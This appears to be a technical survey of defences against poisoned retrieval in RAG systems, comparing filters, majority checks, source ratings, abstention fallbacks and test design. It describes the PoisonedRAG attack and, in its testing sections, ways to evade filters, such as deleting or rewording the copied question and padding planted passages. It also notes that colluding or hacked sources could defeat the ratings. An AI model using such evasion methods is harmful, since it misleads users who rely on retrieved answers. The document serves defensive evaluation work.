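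Misleading text can also make up a larger share of the search results than of the collection. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, added misleading sentences to 30% of a collection of 2,000 Wikipedia documents. On average, 2.3 to 2.5 of the five documents retrieved contained them, or 45% to 50%. In another test, "low-quality" documents made up 20% of the collection but 66% to 73% of the results, while "high-quality" ones made up 60% of the collection and 6% of the results. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the simple, confident wording of the low-quality documents. However, they assigned the labels with BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are, so a "low-quality" document isn't necessarily false.

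The experiments also included several filters, all of which gave results within about 0.05 of those with no filter. This is weak evidence against filtering because the measurement was poor. The answers came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, and another small model judged whether each answer was dangerous. The judge's agreement with human raters was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.12 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and it called answers dangerous 2.8 times as often as people did.

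The test included a perfect filter, which used the true labels to remove every manipulated document. With 30% of documents manipulated, it lowered the danger rate from 14.7% to 10.3%. With 10% manipulated, the rate was higher with the perfect filter (14.3%) than with no filter (9.3%). Because perfect filtering appeared to do harm in that case, the test can't show whether an ordinary filter works.

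### Judging whether a passage is credible

A filter could use a language model to score how credible a passage is, rather than how relevant. *ReliableRAG* (2026) uses GLM-4-Flash to give credibility scores from 0 to 10. The AUROC was 0.86 for whole documents but only 0.67 for single facts, each reduced to a subject, a relation and an object. The scores probably work better on whole documents because these contain more clues, such as tone and other claims that the model can check against what it learned in training. A single fact gives the model little evidence to use if it hasn't already learned the answer.

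A passage that is sound except for one claim can get through a filter because most of its clues suggest that it is credible. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) test such passages in *RAG-Stress* by editing a single assertion to support a wrong answer. They use only questions that the model answered correctly without retrieval, and report that misleading evidence can make it replace a right answer with a wrong one.

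### Checking passages against one another

Another approach, which ReliabilityRAG takes, is to side with the majority of the passages. This works well when most passages are honest and independent. Suppose five passages each give one of two possible answers, and each is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84,

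which is better than trusting any one of them. If each passage is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right only 32% of the time, which is worse than trusting one. Copying also removes the benefit. If four pages repeat the same press release, they give four votes but only one piece of evidence.

Kim and colleagues, who built GMTP, tested a defence of this type named RobustRAG. It gets a separate answer from each passage, extracts keywords from the answers and discards those that few answers share. On Natural Questions, with five planted passages per question and ten retrieved, it reduced the attack success rate from 80% to 54%. On HotpotQA, the rate fell only from 89.5% to 86%. Five planted passages with the same false answer can easily outnumber those with the correct one, since many of the other passages don't contain an answer. RobustRAG also reduced accuracy on Natural Questions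 from 59.5% to 38.5% when nothing was planted.

A majority check can lose accuracy on honest text by removing correct passages that are in the minority. Suppose a shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14. The shop's own page gives the new figure, but three other sites still say 30. All four pages were accurate when written, but a majority check removes the only one that is still right. The same thing happens to a correction, a new medical finding or the first report of an event. Cluster filters would avoid this mistake, but they can remove honest passages that closely resemble one another.

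A detector can check the whole set of passages for conflict without taking a vote. Won and colleagues trained a small model, the Sieve, to read the question with all five passages and estimate the probability that they mix misleading text with a correct answer. If that probability is at least 0.5, the system can leave out each passage in turn and check the rest again. On 113 sets of passages that the Sieve had flagged, 86.7% of the answers were correct after this step.

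This good result may not carry over to text written by people. When two passages contradict each other, removing either one ends the conflict, so the Sieve must have used some other clue to choose. It could have learned to recognise the style of the language model that wrote the misleading passages. One version of the Sieve flagged every medical set with an adversarial passage, although those passages don't contradict the right answer. Won and colleagues instead take this generalisation as a sign that the Sieve detects underlying inconsistencies. Either way, their definition of a misleading set requires at least one passage with the right answer, so the test didn't cover sets in which every passage gives the same wrong answer.

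The answering model can't be relied on to resolve the conflict either. Yu and colleagues held four-turn conversations about subjects such as vitamin doses and retirement savings, in which retrieved documents accumulated from turn to turn. The user pointed out a contradiction in the third turn and asked what to do in the fourth. People labelled a sample of the responses, which avoids the problem with the automatic judge. For all four main models, the share of dangerous recommendations differed by no more than about two percentage points between conversations where the model had acknowledged the contradiction and those where it hadn't.

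### Rating the sources

A source's track record provides information that isn't in the passage. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds a reliability rating for each source to the ranking, without changing the retriever or the answering model. A trustworthy rating is hard to get, however, because a site's reputation may not match its accuracy and checking thousands of claims by hand is slow.

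Hwang and colleagues estimate RA-RAG's ratings by cross-checking. The system first generates questions from the sources' documents. For example, a document that blames COVID-19 on 5G networks leads to the question "What causes COVID-19?" The system gets an answer to each question from each of *N* sources, replaces unsupported answers with "I don't know", and groups answers that mean the same thing. It then works as follows:

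1. Every source starts with a weight of 1.
2. For each question, the system adds up the weights behind each answer and picks the answer with the highest total.
3. A source's reliability, *w*, is the share of its answers that match the chosen ones, leaving out every "I don't know".
4. The source's new weight is *v* = *Nw* − 1.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until the weights settle or it reaches a set number of rounds.

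The system answers a user's question with the same kind of weighted vote, using the final weights. With nine sources, a reliability of 0.9 gives a weight of 7.1, and a reliability of 0.1 gives −0.1. A source that picked at random from nine possible answers would be right one time in nine, and its weight would be zero.

The *Shameless* question had six sources. The one that gave November 2017 had a weight of 6 × 0.89 − 1 = 4.34. The two that gave November 2018 had weights of 0.56 and 0.92, a total of 1.48, so the right date won.

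Hwang and colleagues tested how far this goes with nine artificial sources. The reliable ones were right about 90% of the time and the adversarial ones about 10%, and each source had relevant passages for about 60% of questions. RA-RAG used 200 questions to estimate the ratings and 1,400 others to test the answers. These are the shares that Llama3-8B-Instruct answered correctly on Natural Questions:

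| Method | 1 adversarial source | 4 adversarial | 7 adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-RAG | 73.7% | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Weighted vote with true reliabilities | 74.5% | 69.9% | 55.8% |
| Plain majority vote | 74.0% | 63.4% | 32.7% |
| Ordinary RAG | 61.2% | 45.8% | 29.4% |
| RobustRAG | 67.6% | 45.7% | 20.1% |
| No retrieval | 25.3% | 25.3% | 25.3% |

With one adversarial source, the ratings made no real difference. With seven, RA-RAG's accuracy was 23 percentage points higher than the plain vote's, and it did as well as a system given every source's true reliability. The plain vote is the most useful comparison because, like RA-RAG, it gets a separate answer from each source, whereas ordinary RAG and RobustRAG used the top ten passages from all the sources together.

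Even with perfect ratings, accuracy fell as reliable sources became scarce. When only two reliable sources were left, neither had a relevant passage for about 16% of questions (0.4 × 0.4).

Cross-checking works even when seven of nine sources are mostly false, because the false sources didn't agree with one another. For each question, Hwang and colleagues generated nine wrong answers, and each source that was going to be wrong picked one at random. With seven adversarial sources, a question gets an average of 0.6 × (2 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.1) = 1.5 votes for the right answer and 3.9 for wrong ones. The wrong votes are spread over nine answers, about 0.4 each, so the right answer often wins even the first vote, when all the weights are equal.

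If the adversarial sources agreed on one false answer, it would get nearly all of those 3.9 votes. It would win most of the first votes, the adversarial sources would then get high ratings, and each round would confirm those ratings. Hwang and colleagues didn't test this, but an attacker who controls several sources has good reason to make them agree. In the PoisonedRAG attack, all five passages already support one false answer.

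### Where source ratings fall short

Results with real sources were encouraging but narrower. Hwang and colleagues collected statements by two politicians that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated, and posts from a breaking-news account on X. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each claim was true, using the top 20 Google News results for that claim.

| Source | Claims | Actual share true | Estimated share true | Correct judgements |
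|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 16.5% | 17.5% | 94.9% |
| Politician B | 104 | 60.6% | 53.9% | 93.2% |
| News account | 244 | 73.8% | 66.0% | 79.5% |

The estimates were close, and they put the three sources in the right order. The judgements on the news account were less impressive, because answering "true" every time would have been correct for 73.8% of its posts. Hwang and colleagues explain that few other sources had covered such recent events. The politicians' statements were easier to judge because there was plenty of public information about them, and the search may have returned the published fact-checks. The experiment measured only the ratings, so it doesn't show that they improve answers to users' questions.

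Specialist subjects have the same difficulty as recent news. If only two sources discuss a rare disease or an old piece of software, there is little to cross-check. Hwang and colleagues suggest using expert knowledge in such cases. A source's reliability rating from other subjects is a poor substitute, since a site that is accurate about football can still be unreliable about medicine.

A lone correct source can be outvoted even if it has a good record. In the example of the returns period, suppose the shop's page has a reliability of 0.9. With four sources, its weight is 4 × 0.9 − 1 = 2.6. If the three outdated sites each have a reliability of 0.6, their weights are 1.4 each, or 4.2 together, and they outvote the shop's page. The shop's page would win only if the other three had an average reliability below about 0.47. RA-RAG did well on *Shameless* because the sources that disagreed with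 the right one were very unreliable, whereas outdated pages often come from respectable sites.

The rating also depends on what counts as a source. If a whole forum has one rating, a post planted on a highly rated forum gets that high rating too. Rating each account separately avoids this, but a new account has no record, and most accounts will have too few posts to rate.

Finally, a rating is based on past behaviour, so an attacker who takes over a trusted site also gains its weight. If an attacker had hacked the source that outvoted the others on *Shameless*, the same 4.34 would have counted towards a false date. RA-RAG calculates its ratings in advance, which took 14.8 hours for 1,000 sources on one graphics processor, and a hacked source keeps its old rating until the next update. Hwang and colleagues propose updating the ratings continuously, which would shorten the delay, but the hacked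 source's rating would still not fall until other sources contradicted it.

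## What the system should do when the filter leaves too little

A filter can remove nearly every planted passage and leave the model with no passages to answer from. Kumar and Sahaym ran the released code for TrustRAG's first stage on the top five passages for each of the 100 questions described earlier. Nearly all of those passages were planted. The filter removed 99% of the planted passages and left nothing for 84 of the questions, so the answers to those 84 depended on what the system did next.

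Retrieving more passages before filtering would probably have avoided most of the empty contexts. In another test, the filter received the five planted passages and the five best genuine ones for each question. It removed 99.6% of the planted passages and 12.2% of the genuine ones, leaving an average of more than four genuine passages. But an attacker can plant more than five passages, and some questions have no good passages in the collection.

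A system that is left with too little has five choices:

| Choice | What a mistaken removal turns into | When it is the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | An invented answer, if the model doesn't know | The facts are old and well known, and errors are cheap |
| Abstain | A missing answer | A wrong answer is much worse than none |
| Search again | Delay and expense | Other honest text probably exists |
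| Keep the best passage | Often no error, but a correct removal turns into a miss | The threshold was probably too strict, and an attack is unlikely |
| Pass the case to a person | Waiting and staff time | Errors are costly and such cases are few |

### Answering from memory

When Yoran and colleagues' entailment filter rejects the passages, the model answers from memory, so the fallback is only as good as that memory. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. On one set of questions, they got 12.0% right without passages and 53% to 73% right with the correct passage. Larger models have more facts in memory, but that memory can't include a company's private documents or this morning's news.

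A developer can end up with this fallback by accident. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) asked models three-part questions with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. For example, a student might ask whether a degree qualifies, what English score a course requires and whether an average of 70% is enough, but the material covers only the first two. Filtering can easily cause this gap by removing the only passage that covered the third part.

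With a prompt that only introduced the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover. Adding a sentence that told it to answer only from the material and point out any gaps lowered the rate to zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same sentence lowered the rate from 90% to 6%, but the model also withheld 7% of the answers that the material supported, up from 1%. These results come from a small pilot with 30 cases, all written by one person.

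Some errors remained on the parts the material covered. For example, a model changed "most programmes require 6.5" into a flat statement that the required score is 6.5. When a stronger model did the grading, it found unsupported additions of this sort in 17% of Claude Haiku's answers to covered parts and 19% of Llama's.

### Keeping the best passage

Some filters have a rule against returning an empty context. Quan and colleagues' RAGSentinel keeps the passage nearest to the majority if no passage falls within its radius, although by their formulas at least one always does.

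Keeping the highest-scoring passage can retain a good one that narrowly missed the threshold. But if that passage is false, it may do more harm than having none. Setiawan gave models five passages that were on topic but lacked the answer, and told them to abstain if the context was insufficient. The models answered at most 1% of the questions. Setiawan then replaced one of the five with a passage edited to support a wrong answer, such as "Anne Archer" in place of the singer Tami Lynn. The models answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the false name or fact.

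A true passage can also mislead if it is less specific than the question. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) gives the example of a question about which disease lovastatin treats. The expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia, but the retrieved passage mentions only hyperlipidemia, the broader group. The study tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with an option to decline. After allowing for how the models answered with no page, they declined 13.8 percentage points less often when a page named only the broader group than when it named neither the group nor the specific answer. About half of the extra answers were wrong. Telling the model to decline when a page named only a broad category did not solve the problem.

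A relevance filter would probably rank both the edited passage and the hyperlipidemia passage near the top, so the highest-scoring passage left may well be one of these.

### Searching again

A semantic search always returns its top *k* passages, even if the collection has no answer, as Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*. It can't report a failed search the way a web cache can when it has no copy of a requested page, so the system needs its own check to decide whether to search again.

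RINSE checks whether the retrieved passages are sufficient to answer the question before the model writes anything. It combines three signals: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model judges the whole set sufficient. Given a sufficient and an insufficient version of the same example, RINSE ranked the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, averaged over six datasets. A frontier model given the same task scored 78.4%. RINSE takes 36.5 milliseconds per question, so a system could run it every time. However, the percentages measure ranking, and a developer would still have to choose a threshold. RINSE would probably also count a false passage as sufficient if it answered the question.

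Won and colleagues argue that the next step should depend on what went wrong. The system should search again if the evidence is missing, and filter out misleading text if it is mixed with good evidence. Repeating the same search after an attack is of little use, because the planted passages were written to match that question. The system would need to exclude the passages it had already removed, reword the query or search a different collection.

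A second search can also use a different kind of source. When a passage named only a broad group of diseases, Rayeed and colleagues looked the group up in an ontology, a structured list of diseases and their subtypes. The diseases listed under the correct group included the right answer 98.5% of the time. But the system often failed to identify the group from the passage or to choose the right disease from the list, and the complete process recovered the answer for only 26.8% of the facts.

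### Whether models know when to abstain

To abstain, a system needs either a rule outside the model, such as refusing whenever the context is empty, or a model that can detect when its evidence is insufficient. Many models don't do this reliably. Chen and colleagues instructed 12 open models, from 135 million to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and refused up to 29.7% of those with sufficient evidence. Qwen3-14B answered fewer of the unanswerable questions than Qwen3-32B (40.7% compared with 48.7%) but refused more of the answerable ones (27.0% compared with 11.7%).

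These results look much worse than Setiawan's, where models hardly ever answered if the evidence was missing. This is probably because Setiawan removed all the passages with the answer, while many of the insufficient sets in the other study had been sufficient until one needed passage was deleted or replaced. A filter that removes one of two necessary passages creates the second, harder kind of set.

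Retrieval can make models abstain less often. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Some of that drop is desirable, since retrieval often supplies the answer. But *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports that Gemma, an open model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The questions with insufficient context may have been harder, but the result is still a reason not to keep weak passages just to avoid an empty context.

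Training can help models abstain when they lack support for an answer. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) traces unsupported answers to training data that contains only answers, so models are never penalised for answering without support. Training on supported, conflicting and unsupported versions of each question taught models to abstain when retrieval had missed the answer, with no significant loss of accuracy on supported questions. Partly relevant passages remain an open problem.

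Comparing the answer from the passages with the model's answer from memory catches more false passages, but it also rejects many correct answers. In Setiawan's tests, the system abstained if the answer from the passages differed from a confident answer from memory. When the passages were misleading, the share of questions it answered fell from 41.6% to 13.3%. It also abstained on about half of the questions that the model had answered correctly from good passages. Checking each passage for a contradiction with the answer from memory reduced that loss to 31%, with nearly the same protection. Neither check helps if the model's answer from memory is the same wrong answer that the passage gives.

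Abstaining whenever the evidence is insufficient also discards correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that models were right on 35% to 62% of such questions, partly from what they had learned in training and partly by guessing correctly when there were few possible answers. They therefore trained a small classifier to predict wrong answers from two inputs, a label for whether the context was sufficient and the model's confidence in its answer. The system abstains if the classifier's score is below a threshold, which a developer can set strictly for medicine and loosely for creative writing. For a given share of questions answered, this raised accuracy by more than 10% over using confidence alone in the best cases. It gave no benefit for Gemma on MuSiQue, where the model was right only 18.4% of the time.

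### Refusals counted as successful defences

A system that refuses every question never gives the attacker's answer, so its attack success rate is zero. A paper that reports only this figure can therefore make a useless system look secure.

A study of UK building regulations shows how large the effect can be. Yingyan He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, tested an assistant that retrieves both passages and entries from a graph of facts, which it builds automatically from the documents. The defence had three stages:

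- The retrieval stage favours passages from documents on an approved list.
- The graph stage removes numerical claims that contradict a table of official values.
- The answer stage checks each sentence against the evidence it cites, and replaces the answer with advice to consult the original text if any sentence lacks support.

The attacker targeted 72 of 150 questions, and the system answered every question three times. The table counts refusals as incorrect.

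| Defence | Attack success rate | Targeted: answered | Targeted: correct | Untargeted: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 100% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Retrieval stage | 2.3% | 100% | 85.7% | 92.3% |
| Answer stage | 4.6% | 27.8% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Retrieval and answer stages | 0% | 23.1% | 19.4% | 32.1% |
| All three stages | 0% | 20.4% | 16.7% | 15% to 32% |

The full defence had the lowest attack success rate, but it answered fewer than half as many targeted questions correctly as the system with no defence, and about a fifth as many as the retrieval stage alone. Every combination that included the answer stage lost 58 to 74 percentage points of accuracy on untargeted questions. The full defence was correct on 82% of the questions it answered, so measuring accuracy on those alone would also hide these losses.

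The answer stage did not detect the false claims. In the main experiment, it never found a contradiction between an answer and its evidence, and withheld answers only because it couldn't confirm them. In a related test, adding all three stages lowered the attack success rate from 15.7% to zero, but the share of responses without the correct value rose from 52.8% to 88.4%.

The retrieval stage's good result depends on the approved list, which included all the original documents and none of the planted ones. The filter could therefore separate them without judging their content. One variant that used the graph differently lost 32 points of accuracy on clean text. Planted claims could also still reach the model through the graph's descriptions, which the filter did not check.

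Attack success rate can also undercount attacks that worked. In three further cases, a planted notice claimed that a 2026 amendment had changed a value in the regulations. All 18 answers gave the false value as the current rule, but none counted as a successful attack because each still mentioned the true value.

Letting the model answer from memory also distorts test results. If the filter removes every passage and the model still answers correctly, an answer that came from training is counted as a success for the defence. This is a particular risk with older question sets such as Natural Questions.

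### When to involve a person

Yingyan He recommends that a competent person check values that affect safety, such as those for escape routes and guard rails. The model's confidence is a poor way to choose which answers need checking. With planted passages in the collection, the model gave about three quarters of its answers the top confidence rating, but only 61.6% of those were correct, compared with 91.4% of top-rated answers on clean text.

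It may work better to send cases for review according to the subject of the question and how many passages the filter removed. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from answering could still plant obvious fakes for many questions, making it abstain repeatedly or send reviewers more cases than they can handle. Under the cost rule described earlier, review is worthwhile only when it costs less than the expected harm of deciding automatically.

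### Two filters with the same attack success rate

Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 questions, 100 of which an attacker has targeted. Both systems give the attacker's answer to five of the targeted questions, so each has an attack success rate of 5%. A right answer scores 1 and an abstention scores 0. A wrong answer scores −1 in a casual trivia app and −10 in a service that answers questions about medicines.

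| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 885 | 625 |
| Attacker's answers | 5 | 5 |
| Other wrong answers | 70 | 12 |
| Abstentions | 40 | 358 |
| Casual score | 810 | 608 |
| Medical score | 135 | 455 |

System A gives 260 more right answers than System B but also 58 more wrong ones, so A is better for trivia and B is better for medicine, where wrong answers do more harm. If a right answer earns one point, the two systems score the same when a wrong answer loses 260/58, or about 4.5, points.

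The choice of fallback can matter more than the choice of filter. Suppose system B answers from memory instead of abstaining, and is right 60% of the time. That adds about 215 right answers and 143 wrong ones. Its casual score rises to about 680, but its medical score falls to about −762. If *p* is the chance that the remembered answer is right and *c* is the cost of a wrong one, answering from memory is better than abstaining when

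*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

The model needs to be right more than 50% of the time in the trivia app and more than 91% of the time in the medical service.

Abstaining may do harm in medicine too, since someone may need an answer before taking a dose. If each abstention loses 1 point, the medical scores are almost equal, at 95 for system A and 97 for system B. If a pharmacist instead answers those questions correctly, with 0.3 points deducted for each, the scores are 163 and about 706. System B is then the much better choice, as long as the service has enough pharmacists to answer 358 of every 1,000 questions.

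## Testing a filter before relying on it

A filter can do very well in a test by detecting how the researchers made their planted passages, but then fail when someone writes them differently. Kumar and Sahaym mainly looked for this problem. Their study is small, with four collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, one retriever, and 40 test questions for each combination of collection and attack. They re-implemented most of the filters instead of running the original code, and generated most of the planted text themselves from published templates.

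A test of forty questions has a wide margin of error. A filter that fails on 7% of questions still has about a 5% chance of passing all 40. The main differences Kumar and Sahaym found are much larger than this margin, but gaps of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

### Clues in the planted text

The original PoisonedRAG code puts the target question at the start of every planted passage. For the *Shameless* question, the passage would read "When does season 8 of Shameless come back? Season 8 of Shameless came back in November 2018." A filter can catch this passage by looking for the question's exact words, without checking the date. On Natural Questions, a filter that did little more than this caught every planted passage and removed only 2.5% of genuine ones.

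Kumar and Sahaym propose two measurements of such clues, which a researcher can make before running any filter:

- Containment is the share of planted passages that contain the target question word for word, ignoring capitals and punctuation.
- Length overlap is the share of planted passages whose word count lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles for the clean collection.

A test set is suspect if its containment is close to 1 or its length overlap is close to 0. The planted text for the medical collection had both faults. A check that only counted words made no errors on that collection, so a perfect result on it is no evidence that a filter detects anything subtler than length.

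The two measurements are better for judging a test set than for predicting how well a given filter will work. In 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and filter, removing a clue did not have the predicted effect.

Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences to find out how common the clues are. Eight verifiably used planted text that contained the target question. In five others, the planted text had an unusual length or repeated text instead. In one of these, the planted passages had 119 to 162 words and every honest passage had 100, so word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.999. Two evaluations used text with no copied question, and the other six were not described in enough detail to tell. Twelve of the 21 gave no false-removal rate at the threshold they used.

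Two studies can name the same attack but test different text. The PoisonedRAG archive, for example, stores its passages without the question, and the code adds the question when it inserts them, so one team can test the passages with the question and another without it.

### Deleting the copied question

The difference between the archive and the code also allows a simple experiment. Kumar and Sahaym ran each filter on the original PoisonedRAG passages for Natural Questions, first with the copied question and then without it, and changed nothing else. The table gives the error rates at each filter's own threshold. They trained the learned classifier themselves.

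| Filter | With question: planted missed | Honest removed | Question deleted: planted missed | Honest removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 6.5% | 76.3% | 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 14.9% | 7.0% | 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 2.5% | 17.2% | 11.7% |
| Near-duplicate filter | 67.8% | 0.5% | 98.9% | 0.9% |
| Learned classifier | 1.5% | 1.0% | 11.8% | 1.4% |
| Check for the copied question | 0% | 2.5% | 88.2% | 2.3% |

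RAGuard went from missing about a fifth of the planted passages to missing about three quarters. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen planted passage gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest one, fell from 0.953 to 0.758. The copied question had probably helped RAGuard by making the first half of the passage differ from the second and by raising the passage's similarity to the question.

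Cheng and colleagues, who built RAGuard, reported a lower starting miss rate of 3.8% against this attack, so the re-implementation may be weaker than the original. The effect of deleting the question is still clear, because the same code produced both results.

An attacker would lose little by leaving the question out of the planted passages. The retriever returned 99% of them when they included a copy of the question and 93% when they didn't, although Kumar and Sahaym expect a larger drop in a collection of millions of documents.

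Rewording the question in the planted passages can work just as well. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, built a three-layer filter in which one layer compares the question with the opening words of each passage. On Natural Questions, this layer alone cut the attack success rate from 67% to 4% when the planted passages copied the question. When the passages reworded the question, the layer removed an average of only 0.01 documents per question, although the retriever still ranked an average of 4.97 of the five planted passages in its top 50.

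TrustRAG and RAGDefender lost less than RAGuard because they depend mainly on how similar the retrieved passages are to one another. Kumar and Sahaym also ran the released code for both, on five planted and five honest passages per question. With the copied question deleted, TrustRAG removed 98.0% of the planted passages, down from 99.6%, and RAGDefender removed 83.0%, down from 88.4%.

But PoisonedRAG also plants five similar passages per question, and a filter can still use their similarity as a clue after the question is deleted. Zhou and colleagues removed that clue by planting only one passage, and the attack then succeeded half of the time against TrustRAG's first stage.

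The results changed more when the filters received only the retriever's top five passages. TrustRAG removed 99.0% of the planted passages when they included the copied question and 85.0% when they didn't. RAGDefender's rate fell from 71.4% to 59.6%. A filter's miss rate can rise even while less planted text reaches the model. Without the copied question, an average of 0.97 planted passages per question got past RAGDefender, down from 1.37, because the top five held an average of only 2.40 planted passages instead of 4.79.

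### Planted passages of ordinary length

Planted passages in the medical collection were much shorter than honest ones. To remove this clue, Kumar and Sahaym padded them to ordinary lengths with one of three fillers: sentences from honest documents, the same sentences with their words shuffled, or made-up words. These are the shares of planted passages that each filter missed:

| Filter | No padding | Honest sentences | Shuffled words | Made-up words |
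|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6.2% | 36.1% | 0% | 0% |
| RAGuard | 0% | 51.9% | 0% | 0% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 78.1% | 82.7% | 84.3% |
| RAGDefender | 0% | 40.5% | 15.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned classifier | 0% | 98.5% | 98.6% | 97.4% |

The shuffled words act as a placebo. They have the same length and vocabulary as the honest sentences but make no sense, so they help to separate the effect of length from the effect of adding fluent text. The perplexity filter and RAGuard did worse only with the honest sentences, which lower a passage's perplexity, so length did not cause the change. Kumar and Sahaym had used the perplexity filter's failure as the main example in an earlier draft, but they withdrew that example after running the placebo test.

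The learned classifier failed with all three fillers, as expected of a model that uses document length directly. TrustRAG also failed with all three, although it doesn't measure length. Padding probably hurt it by making the planted passages less similar to each other, in which case this test removed two clues at once, length and similarity.

A filter can depend on different clues in different collections. For the learned classifier, deleting the copied question raised the miss rate by 42.1 percentage points on financial documents but by only 0.9 points on medical ones. Matching the lengths raised it by 1.4 points on financial documents and by 98.3 points on medical ones. Someone who tested the classifier only by deleting the question from medical documents would have wrongly concluded that it did not need surface clues.

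### When a good ranking gives bad decisions

With shuffled-word padding, the learned classifier had an AUROC of 0.953, the same as RAGuard's before the question was deleted. But RAGuard missed 19.1% of planted passages in that test, and the classifier missed 98.6%.

This is possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a filter removes passages that score above 0.5, and padding lowers the scores of all the planted passages to between 0.02 and 0.30. If the passages that weren't planted all score below 0.01, every planted passage still ranks above them and the AUROC is 1. But the filter misses every planted passage, because none reaches 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.015 would correct every error.

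At its actual threshold, the classifier removed almost no passages, honest or planted. A new threshold could have corrected only some of its errors, because its ranking was imperfect. With the threshold set to remove 5% of honest passages, it would still have missed 32.1% of the planted ones.

Kumar and Sahaym traced the problem to the length feature. The classifier had learned that short passages were usually planted, so it treated padding as a sign that a passage was genuine. When they retrained it without that feature in a separate comparison, the miss rate with shuffled words fell from 98.8% to 2.6%. A set of decision trees trained on the same features, including length, missed none of the padded passages. The failure therefore had more to do with how this classifier used length than with trained filters in general.

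Recalibration helps with this kind of failure. For the passages padded with honest sentences, Kumar and Sahaym set a new threshold from the scores of held-back honest passages. The new threshold lowered the miss rate from 98.3% to 75.0% but removed another 1.47% of honest passages. A threshold that removed 5% of honest passages would have lowered the miss rate to 57.0%.

Recalibrating the threshold can't help when the score no longer separates bad passages from good ones. With both the copied question and the unusual length removed from the medical passages, the classifier's AUROC was 0.503, no better than chance, and a new threshold changed the miss rate by only 2.9 points. The filter would need a different score or other information about the passages.

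That result exaggerates the danger on medical text, because the retriever returned only 18% of the passages after both changes. A harder test used planted passages that resembled real ones in style and length, with only the target fact changed. On Natural Questions, the classifier's AUROC was 0.518 and it missed 94.8% of these passages. The retriever returned 86.2% of them, so about 82% of the planted passages would have reached the model.

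Between these extremes, a ranking can be better than chance and still not be good enough to use. Without the copied question, RAGuard had an AUROC of 0.758, but if set to remove 5% of honest passages, it would have missed 79.6% of the planted ones, about the same as at its existing threshold. A developer can compare the miss rate at the existing threshold with the miss rate when the filter removes a tolerable share of honest passages. If the second rate is much lower, recalibration is worthwhile, but if both are high, the developer needs to change the score.

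### Other ways of testing

Zhang and colleagues' 2025 benchmark covers a much wider range of attacks, with 13 attacks, seven defences and 15 question sets. It reports both error rates for the filters. However, like seven other evaluations in the survey, it used the copied question and had no control that left the question out.

Two simple filters, one based on perplexity and the other on the length of each passage's embedding vector, changed each attack's success rate on Natural Questions by at most four percentage points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small effect to the variety of honest text in a large collection, which makes it hard to find a threshold that works throughout.

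TrustRAG cut the success rate of every attack to 6% or less, but it also made the system answer fewer questions correctly. This loss is clearest in the test of an attack named Phantom. The retriever returned none of Phantom's planted text, so the test in effect measured accuracy without an attack. In that test, the system answered 99% of the questions correctly with no defence, 96% with the perplexity filter and 82% with TrustRAG.

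The strength of a test also depends on which model writes the planted text. In the benchmark, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 62% of the targeted questions when GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages and on 84% when GPT-4.1 did. A defence tested only on the GPT-4o-mini passages could look better than it is.

Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, tested a filter that uses the answering model's attention weights. These are numbers inside the model that give a rough indication of how much each word of its answer depends on each word of the input. The filter works as follows:

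1. It adds up the attention that the answer pays to each passage, and converts the totals to percentages.
2. If the variance of these percentages is above 26.2, it removes the passage with the highest share.
3. It repeats both steps until the variance is low enough or it has removed as many passages as it assumes an attacker could plant.

With ten passages, the average share is 10%. If nine passages have equal shares, the filter removes the tenth when its share is above about 25%. The idea is that a single planted passage must have an unusually large influence to outweigh the other nine. The filter assumes that planted passages are in the minority and that at least two of the others support the right answer.

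Choudhary and colleagues calculated the variance for clean sets of passages, using one model and a set of questions about recent news, and set the threshold one standard deviation above the average. They then used the same threshold for other models and questions. When no passages had been planted, the filter still removed a passage for 9% to 36% of questions, depending on the model and question set, and accuracy fell by an average of 4% to 6%.

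The false-positive rates of 9% to 36% reported for the attention filter must be shares of questions rather than passages. The filter could remove at most one of the ten passages for each question, so it removed between 0.9% and 3.6% of honest passages. Comparing the 36% with the 6.5% of honest passages that RAGuard removed would make the attention filter look far worse than it is.

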